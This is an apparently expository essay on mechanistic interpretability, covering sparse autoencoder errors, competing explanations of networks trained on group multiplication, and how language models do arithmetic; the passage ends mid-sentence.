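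SAE reconstructions of earlier components of the network predicted 6–10% of the total error of an SAE at layer 20 of the 9B model, and 4–14% of the nonlinear part. Researchers who trace circuits often have these reconstructions already, so they could shrink their error nodes with little extra work. These predictions are also better evidence of structure than predictions from x, which already contains the information the SAE missed. However, they leave about nine-tenths of the total error unexplained.

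### The dispute over "pathological" errors

Earlier in 2024, Wes Gurnee had argued that the errors were more harmful than their size would explain. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, he replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with either their reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the originals. He then used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. For SAEs on the residual stream, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the reconstructions as with the random vectors.

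Gurnee ruled out two simple causes. Changing only an activation's length to match the reconstruction had almost no effect, so shrinkage was not responsible. The gap also remained when he replaced a single token's activation, so errors accumulating across a passage did not fully explain it. Many tokens' reconstructions were about as harmful as random vectors, while others were far worse. Rare tokens were no worse than common ones on average, but tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers.

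He also gave reasons why the result might matter less than it seemed, including that random vectors might be a bad baseline. He imagined a space of 1,000 dimensions of which the model uses only 500. A random vector would then have about half of its squared length in the unused dimensions, where it has no effect. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so an ordinary error of the same length confined to the 500 used dimensions would increase it about twice as much. To explain a ratio of 4.5 this way, the model would have to ignore about 78% of the dimensions.

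Gurnee also suggested that SAEs leave out dense features. GPT-2 Small represents a token's position in about 20 dimensions, so an SAE might need 20 active entries just to record that position. One reader proposed nearly the opposite, that SAE errors could do more damage than random ones because SAEs work. A random error changes every reading in later layers slightly, and the model may filter out such small changes, whereas an error along real feature directions changes a few readings a lot. Gurnee replied that, if this were so, his results should have been more consistent.

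Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the baseline. They replaced the random direction with the difference between two activations from elsewhere in the data, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a combination of features. They also tried differences between random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the two baselines had nearly the same effect.

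They first confirmed Gurnee's result with his own baseline. With the new baselines, the damage was generally much closer to that of the reconstruction, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, but Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious because the comparison still varied considerably between layers. In a forum version of their work, they suggest that the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves could explain this variation.

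Their work also weakened an earlier result of Heimersheim's. *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (2024) reported that moving an activation towards another real activation affects the output more than moving it in a random direction. But moving it towards another activation also subtracts the original one, which does a lot of damage by itself. Heimersheim later added a note saying he was less confident in the result.

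The new baseline removes most of the evidence that SAE errors are unusual, but it doesn't show that they are harmless or that they are noise. An error made of missing features should do about as much damage as another combination of features of the same size, which is roughly what Lee and Heimersheim found at layer 6. End-to-end SAEs, trained to preserve the model's output, have large reconstruction errors that barely change it. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors in the same direction, the damage stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, the average distance between two activations at that layer is about 82.

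### A dictionary for one subject

If much of the error consists of rare features, an SAE should do better on a subject where those features are common. In August 2025, O'Neill and colleagues at the company Parsed tested this on medical text. They trained SAEs for layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens) and compared them with the general-purpose SAEs that Engels and colleagues had studied. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every level of sparsity and preserved more of the model's performance. Their features included ones for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the ear, while examples from a general SAE included features for the words "often" and "overall".

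This is good evidence that part of the ordinary error is structure. The error shrank without more active entries, and linear probes could predict less of what remained, as one would expect if the SAEs had learned some of the missing features. But covering every subject this way would require many dictionaries, and a fair count of bits would include all of them. The medical texts also had a uniform format, mostly multiple-choice questions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary medical writing.

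The nonlinear part did not shrink in the same way. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear, and report a higher nonlinear FVU than for the general SAEs. Since nonlinear FVU is a share of the activation's variance, not of the error, this taken literally means that the medical SAEs left more nonlinear error than the general ones, even though their total error was smaller. Concentrating on one subject seems to help with missing features but not with the rest of the error.

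### Features that form curves and surfaces

The circle example suggests another source of error. The values of a feature with several dimensions, such as the day of the week, can form a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. An SAE can approximate a circle better by placing more entries around it, but those entries are then unavailable for other features.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treated this as a problem of allocating the SAE's entries among features. Feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and gets nᵢ entries, which leaves a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) whenever it occurs. With N entries to allocate, the best SAE minimises the sum of pᵢ × Lᵢ(nᵢ) over all features. If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, one entry is enough for each, so the SAE learns the N most common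 features.

Manifolds can change which new dictionary entry would reduce a sparse autoencoder's average loss the most. Suppose a circle occurs in 10% of inputs, and one more entry for it would reduce the loss on those inputs by 0.001. The average reduction across all inputs is 0.0001. Suppose also that a feature with no entry occurs once in 20,000 inputs, and an entry for it would reduce the loss on those inputs by 0.9. The average reduction is only 0.000045, so training would favour another entry for the circle, even though the circle already has many.

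What happens at large sizes depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of features falls with their rank as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each manifold falls with its number of entries as n^−β. If α is smaller than β, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. One common manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where all the other features were single directions, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

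In the second case, the total error falls as N^−β. With β = 0.05, a tenfold increase in size reduces it by only about 11%, so the error could seem to level off over the range of sizes that researchers can train. The true error would then include millions of learnable features that the autoencoder missed because it used its capacity on a few common curves.

Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs behave this way. They estimated β at about 0.05 from SAEs trained on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. One of their estimates of α, based on how language models improve with size, is between 0.07 and 0.34. For another, they measured how often SAE entries are active and found that this frequency fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of 0.57 to 0.74. They took this to mean that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent should equal 1 + α, which would make α negative,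 so this estimate doesn't support their concern.

The strongest evidence against the concern comes from Michaud and colleagues' own experiments. Every point on a hollow sphere is the same distance from the centre, but real features usually vary in strength. When the researchers let the distance vary, the SAEs stopped improving after about two entries per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They also found few entries with nearly identical neighbours in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE that they examined closely, those neighbours were never active.

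Autoencoders designed for manifolds, such as the block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues, offer a more direct test. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, using the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, a newer language model. Its autoencoder reconstructs the product of every pair of numbers in the activation instead of the numbers themselves. Each entry can then measure a sum of squares, such as x₁² + x₂². This sum equals 1 at every point on a circle of radius 1, so a single entry can recognise the whole circle.

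They compared three versions. Each entry measures one squared direction in the most restricted version, combines a few directions in the second, and can combine any number in the third. The error fell consistently from the first version to the third across the layers they tested. Most entries in the second version needed no more than about five dimensions, and some represented recognisable groups, such as references to the United States or uses of the word "drug" arranged between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

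This shows that activations contain structure that single squared directions miss. But each version includes the previous one as a special case, so we would expect the extra freedom alone to improve the fit. Dooms and colleagues did not add up the bits to check whether the improvement justified the more complicated entries. They also did not ablate the entries, which they name as the most useful next step, so we don't know whether the model uses these shapes.

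They also found that when autoencoders differed only in how strongly they favoured sparsity, their individual entries agreed by just 15–50%, while the overall space they captured agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. What an autoencoder leaves out may therefore be fairly stable too, even when its individual entries vary.

### What would settle the question

The error is unlikely to be all noise, because SAEs miss features that models are known to have, and a dictionary trained on one subject recovers part of the error. It is much less clear whether the nonlinear part is structure, because it could come from the geometry of the network's features or from mistakes made by the SAE.

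The best evidence for structure would be a description of the error developed on one set of texts and tested on another. The description should save more bits than it takes to state, and changing the parts of the error it describes should alter the model's output as predicted. The same procedure should fail on random vectors with the same covariance as the error, and on a network with random weights. The last control matters because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that SAEs for random networks often score about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs for trained networks. The 5-point difference in interpretability between the linear and nonlinear errors has not passed such a test.

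Researchers could test whether the details of the error are noise by adding to each reconstruction the error from another token, matched for size and context. If the details are noise, the model should behave almost as it does with the true error. If its predictions get much worse, it was using those details. This test would also clarify the experiment in which adding back part of the error restored performance. The model might need the specific information in the error, or it might need only activations with a realistic amount of variation.

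Researchers could test whether geometry causes the nonlinear part of the error by comparing nonlinear FVU for an ordinary SAE and an autoencoder with multidimensional entries, using the same total number of bits for each. If it were much lower for the second, much of the supposed floor would have come from describing curves with straight lines. If it were the same for both, the next explanation to test would be the SAE's own errors, which researchers could measure in an artificial network whose features they had chosen.

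## Three explanations of networks that learn group multiplication

Small networks that learn exact mathematical tasks are much easier to check than language models, because mathematicians understand the tasks completely and researchers can run every possible input. Yet in 2023 and 2024, three teams each published a different explanation of networks trained on one such task, combining two rearrangements of five objects into one. The first explanation was short and covered many related tasks, but it left one step unexplained. Each later team found structure in the neurons that earlier teams had missed.

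### Groups, cosets and representations

A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Turning a clock hand by a whole number of hours gives a group of 12 operations. A turn of 7 hours followed by a turn of 8 has the same effect as a turn of 3, so combining turns is the same as modular addition.

The 120 shuffles of five cards in a row form a larger group, called S5. "Multiplying" two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the order matters. For example, with three cards in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

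A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. The 24 shuffles that don't move the card in place 5 form a subgroup of S5. This subgroup divides all 120 shuffles into five cosets of 24, according to where the card from place 5 ends up. Sorting the shuffles by which card ends up in place 5 gives a second set of cosets. On the clock, turns of 0, 3, 6 and 9 hours form a subgroup, and {1, 4, 7, 10} is one of its cosets. The only subgroups of a clock with a prime number of hours are the whole group and the turn of zero.

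A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For the clock, the matrix for a one-hour turn can be the one that rotates the plane by 30 degrees. For shuffles, the matrices can be the 5 × 5 matrices that rearrange a list of five numbers. Rearranging a list never changes its total, so this representation splits into a one-dimensional part for the total and a four-dimensional part that doesn't split any further. A representation that doesn't split is called irreducible, and this four-dimensional one is called the standard representation.

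S5 has seven irreducible representations. The one-dimensional sign representation assigns +1 to a shuffle if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. Multiplying the standard representation by the sign gives another four-dimensional one, the sign-standard representation.

### Clocks and pizzas

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed small transformers that had learned modular addition, in this case adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) summarise their explanation in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle θₐ = 2πfa/n, where n is 113 and f is a frequency. It then adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b, and gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest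 for the right answer.

One frequency isn't enough in practice. With f = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. With f = 40, the neighbour is 127 degrees away and scores −0.61, so adding the two scores clearly separates the answers. The networks used between three and eight frequencies.

Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to the attention mechanism. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with fixed, uniform attention and reported a different method, which they called the "pizza" to distinguish it from the earlier "clock".

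The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the same direction, but closer to the centre. Both pairs add up to 6. The method fails for opposite numbers, because the midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are 6 and 8. A second frequency solves this. At f = 2, for instance, 0 and 6 fall on the same point, so their midpoint is no longer at the centre.

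Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained in 2024 how neurons could get from the midpoint to the sum. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, describe the idea. Each neuron has a phase φ and computes ReLU[cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ)], where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It then adds to the score of each candidate c in proportion to cos(θ_c + 2φ). If the phases of many neurons are spread evenly around the circle, their total approximates an integral over φ, and this integral is proportional to

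|cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the score that the clock account predicts. The first factor is zero for opposite numbers, so explaining the nonlinear step also explains why these networks need several frequencies.

Two papers from 2025, with the same two lead researchers, argue that all these networks have more in common than the names suggest. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from several remainders. If a number on the 12-hour clock leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, it belongs to {1, 4, 7, 10}. If it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, it belongs to {3, 7, 11}. These sets are cosets, and only 7 is in both. McCracken and colleagues argue that neurons do something similar with "approximate cosets", which are sets of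 numbers that lie close together on a neuron's circle. They replaced first-layer neurons with pure sine waves in networks of many designs, and the networks generally stayed accurate. They also predicted that the number of frequencies would grow only with the logarithm of n, and found that it did.

The prediction about frequencies is a stronger test than the claim about approximate cosets. That claim follows once researchers know that the neurons are sine waves, because any sine wave is positive on one unbroken stretch of its circle. McCracken and colleagues also allow the clock and the pizza to be different ways of carrying out the same general method.

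Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't arise in practice. They analysed a "clock" network and a "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two numbers accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency, and those two numbers traced out the pizza's disc. The reason is simple if each neuron uses the same phase for both inputs, because then

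cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ.

Every neuron's input depends only on the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. But in networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding their embeddings, the phases vary independently, so describing the neurons' inputs takes four numbers. The result also covers only the inputs to the first layer of neurons. Any network that answers correctly must eventually compute something that depends on a + b, so the remaining question is where it does this.

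### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock account to every finite group. Rotations are the irreducible representations of the clock group, and adding angles is the same as multiplying rotation matrices. They proposed that a network trained on any group does the following:

1. Look up the matrices of the two inputs in some irreducible representation.
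2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix of the right answer.
3. For each candidate, multiply this matrix by the matrix of the candidate's inverse, and use the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the score.

The trace of a 5 × 5 shuffle matrix is the number of cards that stay in place, and in the standard representation the trace is one less. A candidate's score is therefore the number of cards it puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and no other candidate scores more than 2.

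The evidence looked strong. In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the tables of input weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, 16 for the standard representation (4 × 4 matrix entries) and one for the sign. Traces in these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Chughtai and colleagues could also read the entries of the product matrix from the neurons. Removing the standard part of that product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing (4.79). Similar measurements supported the explanation across seven groups and two architectures.

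These tests show that the neurons contain information about the product and that the network depends on it, but not how neurons that can only add their inputs and apply a ReLU multiply two matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked this out explicitly only for one-dimensional representations, where the matrices are single numbers.

They also reported that the matrices of the two inputs and their product explained 88% of the variance of the neurons assigned to the standard representation. Ablating the other 12% didn't affect performance, and they guessed that this residual was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU.

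### Tracking cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on shuffles of five and six cards. They could not find matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, but they found that each neuron responds to cosets.

One of their examples is a neuron that helps determine whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to place i, and the second shuffle moves whatever is in place j to place 1. The card ends up in place 1 only if i = j. The neuron receives 2i − 6 from the first shuffle and 6 − 2j from the second, for a total of 2(i − j). It is active if i is larger than j, and a second neuron with the signs reversed is active if i is smaller than j. If either neuron is active, the card doesn't go to place 1, so the network can lower the score of every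 shuffle that puts it there. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of a starting place and a final place, and their answers together identify the combined shuffle.

This example also sheds light on the residual of 12%. One can divide the variance of the first neuron's output into the same four parts that Chughtai and colleagues measured:

| Part of the neuron's variance | Measured by Chughtai and colleagues | Calculated for the example neuron |
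|---|---|---|
| Depends on one input alone | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Depends on the other input alone | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Depends on the product | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Left over | 12.1% | 10.6% |

The example uses evenly spaced values, and other values would give somewhat different shares, so the close match may be partly luck. But a neuron that compares two places and does no matrix multiplication should leave a residual of about this size.

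To search for cosets systematically, Stander and colleagues compared the variance of each neuron's inputs within the cosets of a subgroup with the total variance, for all 156 subgroups of S5. In the vast majority of neurons, the variance within the cosets of the best subgroup was less than a millionth of the total. Trying 156 subgroups will produce some reduction by chance, but far less than this. They then removed every neuron that didn't fit any subgroup. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

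Much of the earlier evidence fits this account equally well. Counting the cards that a candidate puts in the right place is the same as counting the cosets that it shares with the right answer, so the network's scores should correlate with traces even if it never multiplies a matrix. Stander and colleagues also listed findings that they think matrix multiplication can't explain:

- The neurons concentrate on cosets, which the matrix account doesn't predict.
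- Neurons that track the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that track different but closely related subgroups, the average is −0.2%, even though these neurons often belong to the same representation.
- Neurons that track one particular subgroup use one irreducible representation in some training runs and another in others. The matrix account would treat these as different circuits, although they behave identically.
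- Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which makes negative numbers positive, reduces the loss.

### Interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues became confident in the coset account only after they intervened on the networks and saw the effects they expected. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. This group has no useful subgroups because 53 is prime, so these networks cannot be using cosets.

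| Intervention | Accuracy, shuffles of five cards | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' weights | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.7% |
| Use the absolute value in place of ReLU | 100% | 99.9% |
| Add noise centred on +1 | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83% |

Every effect was in the same direction in both groups, although the noise did more damage in the second. The loss also fell in both when the absolute value replaced the ReLU, a result Stander and colleagues had counted against the matrix account. Wu and colleagues give a reason for it that doesn't depend on cosets. ReLU(t) equals (t + |t|)/2, and the t/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, leaving only the |t|/2 parts. Using the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the scores, which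 raises the probability of the correct answer when the network is already right.

The interventions could have refuted the coset account but didn't. They provide little support for it, though, because networks that work in another way pass the same tests. The measurements of individual neurons are much better evidence, because a neuron in the network for addition modulo 53 could not have given the same result. Since 53 is prime, that group has no nontrivial proper subgroups on whose cosets a neuron could be constant.

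### Vectors that shuffles rearrange

The coset account still left several choices open. In the example, the numbers that the neuron receives cancel only when i = j. If two places had the same value, the numbers would also cancel for some pairs where i ≠ j, and the account didn't rule this out. It also didn't fully determine the output weights or mention the bias, a fixed amount that the network adds to each answer's score.

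Wu and colleagues looked for structure that would settle these choices, and the simplest case is the sign representation. Write s(x) for the sign of shuffle x. Two neurons and the bias give a candidate z the score

s(z) − s(z) × ReLU[s(x) − s(y)] − s(z) × ReLU[s(y) − s(x)].

If x and y have equal signs, both differences are zero, so both neurons are inactive and the score is s(z). Even candidates get +1 and odd ones get −1, which is right because two shuffles with equal signs combine into an even one. If x is even and y is odd, the first neuron outputs 2 and the second 0, so the score is s(z) − 2s(z) = −s(z). If x is odd and y is even, their outputs are swapped and the score is again −s(z). Odd candidates now correctly get +1. This circuit multiplies two signs using only addition and ReLU, but it narrows the 120 candidates just to 60.

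For larger representations, Wu and colleagues found that each circuit uses a small set of vectors that every operation in the group only rearranges. They call it a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. The standard representation of S5 has a ρ-set of five vectors, one for each place in the row. With four cards, the four vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron, a shape they found in the weights of a trained network.

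The circuit projects these vectors onto one fixed direction, which gives each place a number as its label. It has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of a starting place q and a final place p. The neuron takes the label of the place whose card the second shuffle moves to p, subtracts the label of the place where the first shuffle puts the card from q, and applies a ReLU. If the result is positive, the neuron lowers the score of every candidate that moves the card from q to p. Stander and colleagues' example neuron has this form. The new claims are that all 25 neurons use the same labels and that every pair has a neuron.

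A reader can follow the whole calculation with three cards, labelled 1, 2 and 3. The first shuffle swaps places 1 and 2, and the second swaps places 2 and 3. The candidate answer, "leave every card where it is", is wrong.

| Card starts in | First shuffle moves it to | Where it must be for the candidate to be right | Difference | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 1 | −1 | 0 |
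| Place 2 | Place 1 | Place 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Place 3 | Place 3 | Place 2 | −1 | 0 |

The candidate gets a total penalty of 2. For the right answer, the second and third columns would be identical, so the penalty would be zero. If the labels are all different, every wrong answer gets a penalty, because the two columns contain the same three labels in a different order. Their differences add up to zero but aren't all zero, so at least one must be positive. The right answer therefore always has the highest score, and the calculation never multiplies matrices.

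The penalty also depends only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, not on which two shuffles the network received. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. It makes the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

For a single neuron's input weights, the ρ-set account adds nothing to the two earlier accounts. Wu and colleagues prove that these weights have the ρ-set form exactly when they satisfy both earlier descriptions, that is, when they come from one irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. The earlier accounts did not explain how the neurons fit together.

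### Turning the accounts into proofs

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and tested the coset and ρ-set accounts by using each in a compact proof, which guarantees a minimum accuracy without running the network on every input. For the ρ-set account, the verifier builds an idealised copy of a network in which the circuits are exact. This copy is bi-equivariant, so the verifier needs to run it on only one pair of inputs to find the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. It then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the copy's, and counts an input as correct if the gap is larger than this bound.

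On average, the ρ-set account guaranteed at least 50.4% accuracy and the coset account 0%, while the networks' true accuracy was 100%. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds. The difference is small in absolute terms, but it should increase with larger groups, because the time for a full check grows with the cube of the group's size and the time for the proof grows only with the square.

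The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for roughly half of the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees and found two ways in which many of them differed from the explanation. In some, the neurons didn't all use the same labels. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, so training may have stopped at a poor solution. In others, some of the pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the networks for modular addition approximate an integral.

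The remaining 55 networks had an average guarantee of 91.7%. The proof was bound to do better on these networks because it relies on the same conditions that define them, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. It is more informative that the proof failed where the account was wrong, even though all 100 networks fit both earlier descriptions. Measuring only how well individual neurons matched those descriptions would not have revealed the problem in the other 45.

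A high guarantee is strong evidence for an account, but a guarantee of zero, like the coset account's, doesn't refute one. A compact proof has to use worst-case assumptions about whatever an explanation leaves open, and the coset account leaves a lot open. Its idealised networks did give the right answer the highest score, but by less than the possible error. Wu and colleagues, who wrote the proofs for both accounts, accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. They also say that turning an informal explanation into a proof is an informal step, and that the coset account contains real observations which the zero doesn't reflect.

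### Why one four-dimensional representation is more common

Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn simpler representations more often, and they measured simplicity by dimension. Over 50 training runs on S5, dimension predicted only roughly which representations the networks learned. Networks often learned five-dimensional representations, and they learned the standard representation much more often than the sign-standard one, although both have four dimensions. By their reckoning, the sign-standard representation should have performed better than the standard one for weights of the same total size. They concluded that their measure was inadequate but that a better one might exist.

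The ρ-set account supplies one. Shuffles rearrange the five vectors of the standard representation. In the sign-standard representation, an odd shuffle also reverses each vector, so the set must contain ten vectors, the original five and their opposites. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every pair of vectors, so the standard representation needs 25 neurons and the sign-standard needs 100. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely had 128 neurons, so a complete sign-standard circuit would have used most of them. The six-dimensional representation has at least 20 vectors and would need at least 400 neurons, and none of the 50 networks learned it.

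Wu and colleagues report that all the representations fall in the same order whether ranked by the size of their smallest ρ-set or by how often networks learn them. But Chughtai and colleagues describe three of the representations as about equally common, so the order of those three by frequency is uncertain. For one of the three, Wu and colleagues give a smallest set of 12 vectors, but the subgroup they list with it implies 10, which would tie it with the sign-standard representation. The difference between 25 and 100 neurons doesn't depend on these details.

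A preference for simplicity therefore helps predict what these networks learn, but only if researchers measure simplicity by the number of neurons the network has to build. A mathematician would naturally use dimension, but by that measure the two four-dimensional representations are equally simple. Researchers could use the number of neurons only after someone had worked out the mechanism.

### Elegance and the unexplained step

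This history gives some support to critics of neat explanations. The matrix multiplication account was elegant, covered every finite group, included the clock as a special case, and passed several ablation tests. But its central step had no mechanism behind it, and the neurons turned out to do something else.

But the ρ-set account, which replaced it, is also elegant, and it is more unified. It explains why neurons use a single representation, why they are constant on cosets, what the bias does, and why one representation is more common than another. It is also easier to refute than the two earlier descriptions, which were true of all 100 networks partly because they specified so little. The ρ-set account predicts shared labels and a complete set of pairs, and it was wrong about 45 of the networks.

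The history also complicates the advice to pay attention to residuals. The 12% of variance that Chughtai and colleagues set aside seems to have been as harmless as they thought. The real gap in their explanation was the ReLU step. No measure of variance would have revealed it, because the parts of the neurons they could name accounted for most of the variance without explaining how the neurons produced it. The most useful misfit was that networks learned two representations of the same dimension unequally often, which Chughtai and colleagues reported as evidence against their expectation.

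The ρ-set account also leaves some networks unexplained, and the share varies by group. It failed to describe 48% of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained on shuffles of four cards, and 78% of those trained on the even shuffles of five. Larger ρ-sets, relative to the size of the group, seem to make missing pairs more likely. McCracken and colleagues conjecture, based on Stander and colleagues' results, that networks trained on any group use approximate cosets. They don't cite Wu and colleagues. To support the conjecture, researchers would have to show how the neurons that respond to cosets combine, including in the networks with missing pairs. Finding more of these neurons would not be enough, since all 100 networks trained on S5 had them.

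## Do language models follow one algorithm or many heuristics?

Unlike the small networks trained only on group multiplication, a language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and nothing in its training requires it to use the same method for every sum. It might follow a single algorithm or combine many heuristics, rules that each cover only some sums. A short explanation that fits most of the evidence is probably close to the truth if language models usually learn one algorithm, but it will usually describe only part of what they do if they accumulate heuristics.

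Three teams have explained how language models do arithmetic, and two of them studied some of the same models.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered all four arithmetic operations and numbers up to 300. To find which parts of a model matter for arithmetic, they replaced one part's activations with those from a different prompt and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed.

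In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the multilayer perceptrons compute the answer. With everything outside this circuit fixed at its average activation, the correct answer's score averaged 0.96, on a scale where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the intact one. The score was still high when only 200 neurons, about 1.5%, were kept in each of the later layers.

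Most of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to even first numbers, to results with a particular last digit, or to two identical numbers. The team matched neurons to such patterns automatically. If k prompts fit a pattern, a neuron counts as a match when at least 60% of the k prompts that activate it most strongly are among them. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation match at least one pattern.

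Three invented rules of this kind are enough to find 36 + 59:

- The result is between 80 and 110.
- The result is divisible by 5.
- The result leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7.

Suppose a separate neuron detects each of these facts and adds 1 to the score of every answer that fits. The answer 100 fits the first two facts and gets 2. Only 95 fits all three, so it gets the highest score, although no single neuron identifies it.

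Ablation supports this explanation. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that matched one rule, accuracy on the prompts covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other prompts generally fell less. The model still got many of the covered prompts right, which makes sense if several rules apply to each prompt.

The researchers could not identify a pattern in the remaining 9% of the neurons. Many of the others are unreliable, so a neuron that responds to even first numbers may stay inactive for some of them. The researchers also chose the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and they set the 60% threshold by judgement. The 91% figure therefore shows that human categories roughly fit most of these neurons, but not that they capture everything the neurons do.

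A larger gap is how a neuron could detect a property of the sum. A neuron in GPT-J is active when its total, a weighted sum of its inputs, is high enough. If those inputs describe the two numbers separately, the total for a + b is an amount u(a) plus an amount v(b). The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain u(1), u(2), v(3) and v(4). A neuron that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't respond only to sums of 5. Other neurons have to compute something about the sum first, and a list of rules doesn't explain how they do it. Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

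### Rotations on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They described the activation for a number a with nine functions:

- a itself
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

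Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, at a position that repeats every T numbers. The first function adds a straight line, which stretches the circle into a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the correct number's activation. This raised the score of the right answer by up to 8.34. Substituting the nine-function helix raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much. The nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by up to 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by up to 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any arrangement of the numbers.

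According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds by turning the dials. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring the two helices to the last position. The perceptrons in layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 convert it into an answer. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

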